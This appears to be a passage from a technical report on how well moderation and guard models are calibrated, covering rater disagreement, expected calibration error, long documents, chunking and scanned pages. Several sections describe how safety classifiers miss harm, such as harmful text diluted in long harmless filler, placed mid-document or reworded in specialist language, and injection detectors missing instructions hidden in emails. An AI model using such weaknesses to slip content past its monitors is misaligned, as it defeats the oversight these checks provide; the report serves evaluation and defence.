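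Specialists using a clinical scale can agree more closely. Three psychiatrists in the study by Krishnan and colleagues rated 20 posts independently and never differed by more than one level. Their weighted kappa, a similar measure of agreement, was between 0.94 and 0.96, although 20 posts is a very small sample.

Annotators agree less on other material. *DisaBench* (2026), a benchmark of harms to disabled people, found an alpha of 0.63 on whether a prompt was harmful but only 0.43 to 0.56 on aspects of its severity. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators used a four-point scale to rate prompts that a strong guard model had misclassified. When they disagreed, their ratings were mostly one step apart, but agreement was still only moderate with the scale reduced to safe or harmful.

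The lowest agreement figures come from *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026), which studied the severity of cyberbullying in Instagram comments. Five crowd workers had rated each comment as not cyberbullying, mild, moderate or severe. The paper focused on 9,553 comments that most workers considered cyberbullying and for which one severity level got more votes than any other. All five workers chose the same level for only 4.1% of these comments. The ordinal alpha was 0.32 for the whole collection, which includes many comments that were easy to recognise as harmless. It was 0.19 for the mild, moderate and severe ratings of the 9,553 comments, which means the workers disagreed about 81% as much as they would have by chance.

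The workers had a written scale with an example for each level, so vague instructions probably aren't the main reason they disagreed. Professional moderators might agree more, and the comments date from 2013 to 2015, when some slang and norms were different. Still, a customer-service company is more likely to receive insults like these than the carefully graded answers in the BingoGuard test.

### Calibrating to a disputed level

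When raters disagree this much, many items have no single true level for a classifier to match. Suppose 100 comments each get three votes for moderate and two for severe, so the majority label is always "moderate". A classifier that gives each comment a 60% chance of being moderate and a 40% chance of being severe matches the votes exactly, but it looks underconfident against the majority labels. It is right 100% of the time with 60% confidence, so its ECE is 0.40. A classifier that returns "moderate" with 100% confidence has an ECE of zero, even though two of the five votes on each comment were for severe.

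Bisharat and colleagues therefore compare a model's output with the whole spread of ratings. This standard is still somewhat noisy, because five ratings are only a sample of what people think. In their simulation, a model that predicted exactly how the whole pool of raters would divide would still have an average squared error (Brier score) of 0.069. A model trained on majority labels had an error of 0.294, so most of its error came from the model rather than from the sampling of raters. Fitting its output to human ratings can reduce that error, but a classifier's confidence was barely better than chance at predicting which comments people would dispute.

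Severity levels are still worth checking when raters disagree. If raters differ at random, their errors largely cancel out over many items. If individual ratings are typically off by one level, the average over 100 items would be off by only about a tenth of a level. A company could therefore check whether items its classifier scores at level 4 get an average rating of about 4 from raters, even if it couldn't settle the right level for any one item.

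Consistent differences between raters don't cancel out. In *DisaBench*, the four raters had median harm ratings ranging from 2 to 4 but ranked the categories of harm almost identically (correlation 0.99). People may therefore agree on which harms are worse but not on how many points each deserves. A level calibrated to one panel could be two points too low for another.

Letting raters choose more than one severity level can reduce false precision. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) includes instructions that let raters select every toxicity level that could reasonably apply to a comment. If raters would accept either level 3 or level 4, a classifier that returns 4 is correct. A company could also base its policy on the most severe level that a reasonable rater would choose, which a single average doesn't show.

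The classifier tests described here all used machine-readable text, so applying their results to scans and photos is an inference. Human ratings of pictures also seem to vary. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of safety ratings for AI-generated images, women gave higher average harm scores than men. Annotators also agreed less about harm to others, which moderation scales usually measure, than about harm to themselves.

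If a company compares channels by having one team rate its chat messages and a stricter team rate its scanned pages, the classifier will seem to underrate scans even if it scores both channels the same way. The company can avoid this by having the same people rate a mixed batch from every channel.

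## How well calibrated are moderation models on chat text?

Most moderation models are poorly calibrated even on chat text. In the main studies, a model's confidence usually differs from its accuracy by 10 to 25 percentage points on average, and by more than 50 on a few datasets. The models are usually overconfident. All of these studies measure probability scores, so they provide little evidence about the calibration of severity levels. Those that report expected calibration error (ECE) mostly use the confidence version, which compares a model's confidence in its predicted label with how often that label is correct.

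### Guard models of 2024

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models, the newest from 2024, on 12 public datasets. For the six models that can judge prompts, average ECE ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. All nine can judge a chatbot's answers, and their average ECE on that task ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%. Several models gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence, which their accuracy didn't justify.

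Expected calibration error (ECE) varies widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on a set of simple safety tests and 33.8% on a moderation dataset from OpenAI. The first Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on OpenAI's dataset but 68.1% on the harmful requests in HarmBench, a collection for testing attacks on chatbots. For its ECE to be that high, the model must have confidently called a large share of those requests safe.

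Calibration also varies with which chatbot wrote the text. Liu and colleagues grouped answers to jailbreak prompts by chatbot and found that Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on answers from Qwen and 39.4% on answers from Zephyr. Splitting one dataset among ten chatbots leaves fewer answers in each group, so part of this spread is probably noise.

On the jailbreak prompts themselves, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. Liu and colleagues cite this as a reason to doubt its confidence in real use, but most of the calibration error must come from underconfidence. An F1 of 92.8% means that the model was wrong on at most about 13% of the prompts, so it can't be overconfident by more than 13 points on average, even if it is 100% sure of everything. More than 20 of the 35 points must therefore come from correct verdicts with too little confidence. Pham and colleagues point out that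 underconfident correct verdicts flood the review queue, while overconfident mistakes let harm through automatically. For a company that sends uncertain verdicts to reviewers, WildGuard's miscalibration is therefore more a problem of review costs than of safety.

### General-purpose models and guards on the same items

Hu built the Safety-Flag benchmark from seven existing datasets, which include jailbreak prompts, toxic dialogue, everyday moral judgements and harmless questions that sound dangerous. Each dataset contributes about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful, and each model either flags an item or lets it pass. The table shows the results for six general-purpose language models. Hu reports ECE as a fraction. The last two columns give the share of wrong verdicts on all items and on the half of items where the model was most confident.

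| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE | ECE after rescaling | Errors, all items | Errors, confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 | 0.038 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 | 0.037 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 | 0.051 | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 | 0.035 | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 0.048 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
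| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 0.118 | 46.4% | 33.2% |

Hu leaves Qwen2.5-32B out of the ranking because its runs mixed two levels of numerical precision. The ECE of the other five models ranges from 0.127 to 0.368.

Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B made opposite errors. Llama flagged 85% of the harmless items, including one in which the writer describes coming out to their parents. OLMo flagged only 10% of the harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones, including a statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools.

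These are small open models, and all are now old. For reference, Hu also tested two commercial models from OpenAI. GPT-4.1 mini had an ECE of 0.146, about the same as the better open models. For GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI doesn't reveal the values needed to calculate a probability score in the same way, so customers can see only its verdicts and stated confidence.

Dedicated guards were better calibrated on average. Hu compared four of them with the general-purpose models on six of the datasets, leaving out the moral judgements because guards aren't meant to make them. Two of the guards had been trained on data that overlapped with the test data. Excluding the overlapping results, the guards' average ECE was 0.13, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. Llama-3.1-8B accounts for a good part of that difference. Without it, the general-purpose models would average about 0.17 on all seven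 datasets.

The guards also raised fewer false alarms, but some missed many harmful items. ShieldGemma, from Google, flagged 4% of the harmless items and missed 50% of the harmful ones, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. Llama Guard 3 missed 35%. WildGuard had the best balance, with 13% false alarms and 11% misses.

### Why the lowest ECE can go with the most misses

OLMo has the lowest ECE of the five ranked models but by far the highest miss rate, because ECE measures only whether confidence matches accuracy. OLMo was right on only 68% of the items, and its ECE implies an average confidence of at most about 80%. Llama, by contrast, was right on 54% of the items with a confidence of around 90%.

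Splitting the items by their true label shows that each model was much better calibrated on one group than the other. OLMo's ECE was 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on harmless ones, while Llama's was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. A company that mainly worries about missed harm should therefore ask for the ECE on harmful items.

Pooling the datasets also makes OLMo look better calibrated. Its ECE on single datasets ranged from 0.039 to 0.446 and averaged 0.172, compared with 0.127 for the pooled data. Small samples tend to inflate ECE, which explains some of the difference, but errors in opposite directions on different datasets can also cancel when the items are pooled. The 0.446 comes from BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers on which OLMo missed 94% of the harmful items.

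### What rescaling and review each fix

For the rescaled figures in the table, Hu fitted each model's constant on half of the items and measured the effect on the other half. The best constant was above 1 for all six general-purpose models, which means they were all overconfident. Rescaling cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6 but changed no verdicts, so Llama still flagged 85% of the harmless items.

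The improvement was large, but the items for fitting and testing came from the same seven datasets. In a test closer to what a company would face, Liu and colleagues fitted the constant on a single dataset and applied it to all the others. Even with the dataset used for fitting included in the averages, WildGuard's average ECE on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and the largest improvement among the six models that judge prompts was from 28.5% to 26.3%.

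If people review the half of the items on which Gemma-2-9B is least confident, the error rate on the other half is 8.4%, compared with 17.3% on all items. Reviewing a random half would leave that rate unchanged. For OLMo, reviewing the least confident half lowers the error rate only from 32.2% to 24.7%, because many of its mistakes are among its most confident verdicts. OLMo's low ECE doesn't fix this, and rescaling its confidence scores wouldn't either, because the items would stay in the same order. Reviewing half of all items is also a lot of work for a company with thousands of messages a day.

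The general-purpose models can also state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. This stated confidence was better calibrated than the score from the model's raw values in all six cases (e.g. 0.040 for OLMo), but it was worse at identifying mistakes. A company might therefore want one measure to report probabilities and another to choose what to review.

### Balanced test sets and real traffic

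Half the examples in Safety-Flag are harmful by design, so that a model can't get a good result by flagging everything. Harmful content is far rarer in real chat traffic, which changes what both verdicts and scores mean.

When harmful messages are rarer, fewer flags are correct and the same score corresponds to a lower probability of harm. The same happens if harm is rarer in PDFs than in chat. At WildGuard's error rates, 87% of flags would be correct on a balanced set, where half the messages are harmful, 43% if one message in 10 is harmful, and about 6% if one in 100 is. If the messages otherwise resemble those in the benchmark, a score of 0.8 that is perfectly calibrated on a balanced set would correspond to a 31% probability of harm at one in 10 and 4% at one in 100.

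Even the ranking of models by ECE depends on the mix of harmful and harmless items. If one item in 10 were harmful, Llama's ECE would rise from 0.368 to about 0.65, because there would be more harmless items and Llama is badly miscalibrated on those. OLMo's ECE would fall to 0.09 or less, which looks excellent, but OLMo would still miss more than half of the harmful items.

Hu compares the models' costs with a simple formula:

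cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is the share of harmful content and λ is the number of false alarms that count as much as one miss. Counting a miss as no worse than a false alarm (λ = 1) makes little sense when only 5% of content is harmful, because a model that never flagged anything would have an expected loss of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for OLMo and 0.18 for Qwen2.5-32B. With λ = 10, the expected loss is 0.22 for Qwen2.5-32B, 0.36 for OLMo and 0.50 for flagging nothing.

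### Newer guard models

Guard models have improved since 2024, though calibration has not improved evenly. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, present LLaDA-Guard, which works differently from other guards. Instead of asking the model for a verdict, they hide some of the words in a message and measure how well the model can restore them, once on the assumption that the message is safe and once on the assumption that it is unsafe. The score is the difference:

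s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

A positive score s means that "unsafe" explains the text better than "safe" does. Lek and colleagues convert s to a probability with 1 / (1 + e^−s), which is correct if safe and unsafe messages are equally common. A company with a different mix can correct for this by adding log(π / (1 − π)) to s, where π is the share of its messages that are unsafe. If one message in 10 is unsafe, this correction lowers a probability of 0.8 to the same 31% as before.

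LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) of the 13 guards tested, at 0.0875 over seven datasets. Llama Guard 3, which is two years older, was close at 0.095. Its successor, Llama Guard 4, had 0.127. The largest Qwen3Guard had 0.138, even though it was the best at ranking harmful messages above harmless ones. On one dataset, which contains only harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito, ECE rose to 0.151 for LLaDA-Guard and 0.235 for Qwen3Guard.

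Lek and colleagues also counted the share of all items on which a guard was wrong with more than 90% confidence. This share is arguably more useful than ECE for a company that blocks automatically, because no reviewer would see these mistakes. LLaDA-Guard made few of them, while Qwen3Guard made substantially more.

These figures should not be compared across studies. Liu et al. measured an ECE of 33.8% for WildGuard on OpenAI's moderation dataset, while Lek et al. measured 20.6% for the same model and dataset. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, they measured 19.8% and 8.0% respectively. Differences in instructions, settings or data preparation could explain the gaps. A guard's calibration evidently depends on how a company runs it as well as on which guard it chooses.

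Some newer guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which can make their scores useless for setting thresholds. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guards that can also read images. The one that outputs only a label had an ECE of 4.3%, or 1.5% after rescaling. For the one that reasons first, 99.8% of scores were almost exactly zero or one. With false alarms limited to 1%, it kept about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful items it catches).

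Poor calibration is hard to fix by adding a second model to judge the first. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained separate models to predict whether a guard model's verdict is right, for cases where the guard gives no usable score. On datasets new to these models, the best one had an average ECE of 0.206.

### Commercial services

Commercial services are harder to study, and *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025), the main audit, reports error rates rather than calibration. The audit tested five text services from Google, Jigsaw, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon with more than five million queries between March and August 2024. The vendors have since changed some of these services, and OpenAI introduced a new moderation model shortly after the test period.

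Like Safety-Flag, the audit found both excessive flagging and missed harmful content. On a balanced set of online comments, Google's service flagged 58% of the harmless ones and missed 2% of the harmful ones. On ToxiGen, which consists mostly of hateful statements without slurs and harmless statements about the same groups, Jigsaw's Perspective flagged 1% of the harmless statements and missed 75% of the hateful ones.

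Perspective ranked ToxiGen statements much better than it classified them, with an AUC of 83%. Many hateful statements must have scored higher than most harmless ones but still below the threshold. On the online comments, Perspective missed only 21% of the harmful items. So the threshold worked tolerably on the comments but failed on ToxiGen, even though both datasets are text.

A lower threshold would have caught more of the hate in ToxiGen, but Hartmann and colleagues found that only Perspective gave customers real guidance on choosing thresholds and interpreting scores. Google told customers, "You should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy."

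### Scores that change when the harm doesn't

Rewording a message shouldn't change its score much if the meaning stays the same. In an example from *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), however, a guard model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. The word "unsafe" probably lowered the second score. Liu and colleagues had found that Llama Guard 3 gave a blank prompt a 90.5% probability of being safe, and a prompt containing only the word "unsafe" a probability of 53.1%.

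Pinneri and Louizos tested six guards on automatically generated paraphrases of chatbot answers. Confident "unsafe" verdicts, which a company would act on, were much less stable than confident "safe" ones. When the original answer had a safety score of at least 0.75, a paraphrase changed the verdict in fewer than 1% of cases. When the score was 0.25 or lower, at least one paraphrase changed the verdict in 36% to 75% of cases, depending on the guard.

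These rates are probably too high. A small language model both wrote the paraphrases and checked whether they kept the meaning. In a separate test with its standard settings, only 64% of the sentence pairs it accepted were close in meaning. One of the paraphrases turned "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", which is a different instruction. The evidence from refusals that people wrote and checked is more reliable. Wording usually made no difference to Llama Guard 3's safety score, which averaged above 0.95 for every wording, but in at least one conversation a change of wording moved the score by 0.98.

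Training a guard model to give paraphrases the same score can improve or worsen its calibration as a side effect. It lowered the ECE of the larger Llama Guard 3 from 0.26 to 0.18, but raised the ECE of both Granite Guardian models, which had been well calibrated before.

The wording of the instructions also affects which messages a general-purpose model flags. Hu asked the general-purpose models to answer (A) for "flag" and (B) for "do not flag", and then swapped the letters. After the swap, the share of harmful items OLMo missed on the moral judgements fell from 80% to 2%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. Rewording the instructions cut Llama's false-alarm rate on harmless questions that sound dangerous from 97% to 49%. A company that uses a general-purpose model as its classifier should recheck its threshold after every edit to the instructions.

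The surrounding conversation can also affect the score. Lek and colleagues paired the same safe answer with a harmless question and with a harmful one, and instructed eight guard models to classify only the answer. Qwen3Guard classified the answer as unsafe 42 percentage points more often after the harmful question. For ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which have separate instructions for classifying questions and answers, the difference was less than one percentage point.

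When Lek and colleagues padded prompts with harmless filler, several guards became much less accurate if the harmful part came early. Chat messages are usually too short for this to matter.

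## What happens to the scores when text comes from documents?

Text from documents can raise or lower harm scores. A harmful passage tends to score lower when it is surrounded by a lot of harmless text, while harmless text can score higher because it quotes abuse, reports a crime or uses technical or archaic language. In many companies, harm will also be rarer in documents than in chat, and rare misses barely change the usual calibration measure. Many classifiers also can't process a whole document at once, so software has to cut it short or split it up.

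Most published tests on documents report miss rates and false-alarm rates rather than calibration, and very few cover severity levels.

### Harm surrounded by harmless text

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) inserted prompts and answers from existing safety benchmarks into Wikipedia text and tested 15 guard models on the result, counting strict and loose settings of the same model as separate models. As the total length grew from about 250 words to about 32,000, the share of harmful items the guards caught fell by 50 percentage points on average. The table shows the percentage caught by five of the guards.

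| Guard model | 250 words | 4,000 words | 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 91.9 | 87.0 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3Guard (strict) | 87.9 | 80.0 | 33.5 |
| WildGuard | 86.4 | 13.7 | 0.1 |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7 | 81.3 | 68.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1 | 25.9 | 14.5 |

False alarms hardly changed on average. WildGuard's sharp drop in performance is partly a formatting problem, since 40% of its outputs at the greatest length had no readable verdict and were counted as errors.

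Chen and colleagues also filled whole texts with copies of the harmful item, which made them longer without diluting the harm. The share of harmful texts that guards caught fell by only 18 points, so most of the loss comes from the harmless text around the item. Filler from chats, computer code and Chinese Wikipedia caused similar losses of 33 to 41 points. Guards were also more likely to miss harm in the middle of a text than at the start or end.

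The scores also fell. For six guards, the researchers measured the gap between the raw values for "unsafe" and "safe", which determines the probability score. The average gap for harmful items was smaller in the longest texts on all six. If a gap fell from 2.2 to 0.5, the probability would fall from 0.90 to 0.62, so a company that flags items at 0.8 or above could start missing a harmful one well before the guard's verdict changed to "safe".

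General-purpose models have a similar weakness. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three of them numbered lists of harmful and harmless sentences, up to 6,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and asked which sentences were harmful. The models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences as the lists grew. Llama 3, the model whose results the paper plots, estimated the number of harmful sentences in a list better than it identified which ones were harmful. Its count was also more accurate for lists than for the same sentences judged one at a time, because it flagged far too many single sentences.

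Even a little extra text can change a verdict. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, attached harmless Wikipedia passages to 6,795 harmful questions, as a system does when it looks up documents before it answers. The verdicts of five guards changed in 11% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Going from one passage to ten made little further difference. Chen and colleagues found a steady decline, but they used much longer texts. The template that combined the question with the passages may also have helped the guards find the question. Nothing marks the harmful part of an uploaded PDF, so Chen and colleagues' setup is probably closer to the company's problem.

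The topic of the surrounding text seems to matter less. The guards in *LongGuard* caught about 2 to 4 points more when the filler shared the harmful item's topic than when it was random. But relevant passages changed more verdicts than random ones for three of the five guards that She et al. tested on harmful questions.

### Quoted, reported and formal text

A court record can mention a slur by quoting it, without using it as an abusive message would. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this distinction on replies that challenge hateful posts and often repeat their words. Classification based on Perspective's toxicity score wrongly labelled 20% of the replies as hateful and missed 37% of the hateful posts. GPT-4 had lower error rates, at 9% and 20%. In a comparison that also included replies to misinformation, GPT-4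 wrongly flagged 16% of the replies for which it had mistaken mention for use in a separate test, and 5% of the others.

The researchers name journalism, teaching and legal disclosures as similar cases, but the replies were short, so the rates may not apply there. Documents could be easier, because they usually mark quotations and name the speaker, which people often don't do online. That helps only if the software keeps each quotation with the words that introduce it when it splits the document.

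Scores can be badly wrong on historical text even without any quotation. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) ran a toxicity classifier trained on modern web text on old newspapers and books. It gave a score of 0.99 to a newspaper report of a violent crime. A policy against any description of violence might justify that score, but the classifier also gave very high scores to Bible passages and to advice on managing railway staff that contained the words "fear, hate and strike". The researchers picked these examples from the highest-scoring texts, so the false-alarm rate can't be estimated from them, and OCR errors may have contributed to the scores.

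The same paper compares severity levels on document text, which is rare. Its scale runs from 0, for an objective mention of stereotypes or violence, to 3, for promoting hatred or calling for violence. Claude 3 Haiku often gave a 3 where human raters didn't, GPT-3.5 tended to rate too low, and Llama 3.1 was close to the humans. But the human ratings covered only 15 passages, and all three models are old.

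Technical language can also cause false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that filters designed to protect an AI model from jailbreaks flagged 1.5% of the harmless chemistry questions in one exam-style dataset and 26% in a harder one. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms, so newer models may do better. These tests used questions rather than documents, but a company that tuned its threshold on everyday chat could see a similar jump in false alarms when customers upload laboratory reports.

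Specialist wording may also hide harm from classifiers. In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) rewrote toxic prompts in the language of finance, chemical engineering, sport and social media. The Perspective classifier flagged fewer of the AI-written answers in all four versions, with the largest drops in the technical fields. But the answers may have been milder, which could explain at least part of the drop.

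Ranking seems to remain more reliable than individual scores. In *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), Perspective had an AUC of 0.85 on 500 labelled web documents, not far below the 0.899 on tweets to election candidates. But the datasets differ too much for a close comparison.

### A threshold carried over to emails and tables

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set thresholds on short prompts and kept them for documents, as the company in the example did. The study covers three detectors of prompt injection, an instruction hidden in a text to redirect an AI system that reads it. The detectors return the probability of such an attack, so applying the results to scores for hate or violence is an inference.

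Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless standalone prompts, then applied the same threshold to emails and tables. Some of these contained an injected instruction that either added harmful content, such as a scam, or overrode the system's task. The results table gives percentages.

| Detector | Misses, standalone prompts | Misses, harmful content in documents | Misses, task overrides in documents | False alarms, documents |
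|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 54.8 | 65.0 | 69.3 | 39.7 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (large) | 53.2 | 21.7 | 69.3 | 14.5 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (small) | 83.7 | 90.0 | 96.7 | 2.7 |

The detectors missed only 1% to 14% of a separate set of standalone jailbreak prompts. Across the whole study, miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%.

The false alarms are the clearest evidence that the thresholds didn't carry over to documents. One detector's threshold flagged 1% of harmless prompts but 40% of harmless documents. The misses are harder to interpret because all three detectors already missed more than half of the attacks in the prompts used to set the thresholds. The large Prompt-Guard-2 missed fewer harmful-content attacks in documents than in those prompts, but it also raised many more false alarms.

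*PIDS-Bench* (2026) found a similar problem with legal text. One injection detector caught nearly all the attacks but flagged about 25% of harmless legal texts. That rate varied a lot between training runs, but a simple word-frequency classifier also flagged 25%.

The detectors in Biswas's study process at most 512 tokens, so they would have missed the injected instruction at the end of a longer document. This didn't affect the results, because the longest document had 206 tokens. The median was 19, about the length of a sentence. The study therefore tests the move from prompts to emails and tables with almost no change in length, and the losses that Chen and colleagues measured could add to those it found.

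Biswas also reports a "severity" between 0.99 and 1.00 for the missed attacks. This measures how confident a detector was in its misses, not how harmful the attacks were, and is the average of 1 − p, where p is the attack's score. The figure is high partly because the thresholds were low, between 0.004 and 0.028. An attack counts as missed only if it scores below the threshold, so at a threshold of 0.004 the figure can't be lower than 0.996. But the missed attacks mostly scored well below the thresholds, with averages of roughly 0.001 to 0.007. If the company sent inputs scoring between 0.3 and 0.7 to reviewers, the reviewers would see none of these attacks.

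The detectors still missed most attacks with new thresholds, chosen on harmless documents to hold false alarms to 1%. ProtectAI-v2 missed at least 98% of the attacks. The large Prompt-Guard-2 missed 68% of attacks with harmful content and 96% of task overrides. The scores of attacks and harmless documents overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them well.

A fourth detector failed in a different way. Biswas asked Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, whether each text contained an injection. Its AUC for task overrides in documents was 0.909, but at the threshold set on prompts it missed 80.5% of these overrides and flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents. A lower threshold would help in this case.

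### Why rare misses vanish from the calibration error

On the documents with harmful content, the large Prompt-Guard-2 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.062, which looks good for a guard model. On the attacks alone, the error was 0.907, because the attacks scored about 0.09 on average and should ideally have scored 1. Hu split ECE by true label in the same way for chat.

The two figures are consistent. The test set had 60 attacks among 838 items, and 60/838 × 0.907 is about 0.065, close to the pooled ECE. More generally, suppose a test has N items and a detector gives m of the attacks a score of almost zero:

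1. These attacks fall into the lowest bin, along with many harmless items that also score almost zero. Call the number of items in this bin n.
2. The average score in the bin is about 0 and the share of attacks is m/n, so the gap is about m/n.
3. ECE weights the gap by the bin's share of all items, n/N. The bin therefore adds (n/N) × (m/n) = m/N to the ECE.
4. Adding more harmless items increases N but not m, so m/N shrinks towards zero. The missed attacks still score almost zero.

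Ten harmful documents that receive a score of 0 add 0.01 to the expected calibration error (ECE) of a test with 1,000 documents, but only 0.0001 with 100,000. If one document in 1,000 is harmful, a classifier that gives every document a score of 0 has an ECE of 0.001, even though it misses every harmful document.

The error on attacks alone doesn't shrink like this, but it doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense. Suppose a detector gives each of 1,000 documents a score of 0.01, and ten of them are attacks. The scores are perfectly calibrated, yet the error on attacks is 0.99. A high error on attacks shows that they scored low, possibly because the detector can't tell them apart from harmless items.

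A company can also check how many of the items that passed were harmful. In this test, the large Prompt-Guard-2 passed about 678 items, all with scores below 0.4%, but 13 of them (1.9%) were attacks. A gap of less than two percentage points barely affects ECE, even though the risk was more than four times what the scores implied. The ratio would be lower if attacks were rarer than in this test, and a company that knew the real attack rate could correct the scores for it.

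### Cutting documents off or splitting them

When a document is longer than a classifier can read, the simplest option is to drop everything after the limit. That can work well for sorting documents by topic. In *Beyond Token Limits* (2025), it made little difference whether a topic classifier read up to 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, partly because most of the texts were shorter than 2,048 tokens.

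The harmful content in a document may be confined to one paragraph. If a classifier reads only the first 512 tokens of a 10,000-token report, and a short harmful passage is equally likely to be anywhere in it, the classifier will miss the passage about 95% of the time and give the report a low score, no matter how accurate it is.

The alternative is to split the document and classify each passage. LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail*, a documentation page for a gateway between applications and AI services, describes splitting long prompts into pieces of at most 10,000 characters. At 3,000 characters a page, a 40-page report would need 12 requests. A programming library from RageAgainstThePixel splits long text for OpenAI's moderation service and stops at the first passage the service flags. This gives the same verdict as comparing the highest passage score with a threshold.

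Splitting long texts into passages helps guards find much of the harm they would otherwise miss. Chen and colleagues split texts into passages of 256 words and flagged a text if a guard flagged any passage. At 32,000 words, this raised the average F1 of six guards from 40 to 78. But this method can't find some harm. *AprielGuard* (2025) points out that some risks emerge only over a whole document or conversation, so every passage might look harmless by itself.

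### The highest of 40 scores

Splitting also gives a harmless document many chances to be flagged. Suppose a classifier has a false-alarm rate of 1% per passage and the company splits a document into 40 passages. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33

So the company would flag a third of its harmless 40-passage documents. With 100 passages, it would flag 63%.

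Passages from the same document usually share a subject and style, so their errors are probably correlated. Correlation reduces the total number of false alarms but concentrates them on certain kinds of document. If a classifier flagged either every passage in a harmless document or none, the false-alarm rate for documents would stay at 1%. In a less extreme case, suppose 90% of harmless documents are ordinary letters with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per passage, and 10% are crime reports with a rate of 9.1%. The average is still 1% per passage. If errors are independent within each document, the company flags about 13% of all harmless documents, well below 33%, but that includes 98% of the crime reports.

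In Chen and colleagues' experiments with 256-word passages, the false-alarm rate rose from 14% for texts of one passage to 28% for 16 passages and 45% for 128. If every extra passage had carried the same independent risk as the first three, the rate at 128 passages would have been about 97%. The slower rise is consistent with correlated errors, but this isn't a clean test because the researchers had already removed filler that guard models flagged, and the figures average six guards that may differ widely.

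Splitting raised the overall false-alarm rate from 17% to 29% with the settings that Chen and colleagues chose for each guard and text length. At the 29% rate, if one document in 100 were harmful, only about 3% of flagged documents would be harmful, even if the system caught every harmful one. The researchers also tried adjusting the guards' internal attention to focus on the harmful part. That raised false alarms only to 22%, but it improved detection less than splitting did and requires access to the model's internals.

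If a document has 40 passages and their scores are independent, the company would need a false alarm rate of about 0.025% per passage, or one in 4,000, to keep false alarms at 1% of documents. It can't estimate that rate from the 900 harmless chat messages in its original test. It would do better to label whole documents and choose a threshold for their highest passage scores, which takes any correlation between passages into account. That threshold would only suit documents of roughly similar length.

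The highest passage score also isn't the probability that a document contains harm. If 40 passages each have an independent 2% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 55%, although the highest score is only 0.02. If the true chance per passage were 0.2%, the chance for the document would be 8%, even though the difference between 2% and 0.2% hardly affects the ECE on passages.

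For severity levels, taking the highest makes more sense, since a document is arguably as severe as its worst passage. But a single passage scored too high can raise the whole document's level. If a classifier wrongly gives level 4 to 1% of harmless passages, and these errors are independent, about a third of harmless 40-passage documents will get level 4.

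## What happens when the page is a scan?

To moderate a scanned page, either OCR software turns it into text for a text classifier, or a multimodal model (one that accepts images as well as text) reads it directly. The best current systems make few mistakes on flat, clean scans, so scores probably change little there. Some OCR tools get more than half of the text wrong on pages photographed at an angle. Very few studies have measured how reading errors affect harm scores, so much of the evidence is about how well systems read pages or answer questions about them.

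### Two routes to a score

On its community site, Microsoft describes organisations that use OCR to extract the text from an image and have that text rated for several safety categories before the image reaches an AI model. This lets a company keep the text classifier and severity scale it already uses for chat. But the classifier receives only the extracted text, so it can't detect that a word was crossed out or that half the page is missing.

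Multimodal models keep the layout, but some, including OpenAI's moderation model, don't check images for hate or harassment.

Microsoft's service for images with text can combine the two routes by running OCR and then analysing the words and the picture together. Microsoft's *Multimodal API Private Preview Documentation* listed two limits that matter for scans. The OCR read at most 1,000 characters per image, so it would have missed about two thirds of a 3,000-character page. Images could be at most 2,048 pixels on each side, so a company would have had to shrink an A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch by about 40%. Microsoft has since raised the size limit to 7,200 pixels, which is enough for an A4 page at 600 dots per inch, but a company may still have to compress the file to meet a 4 MB limit. A company should check how much of a page the OCR reads before relying on any such service.

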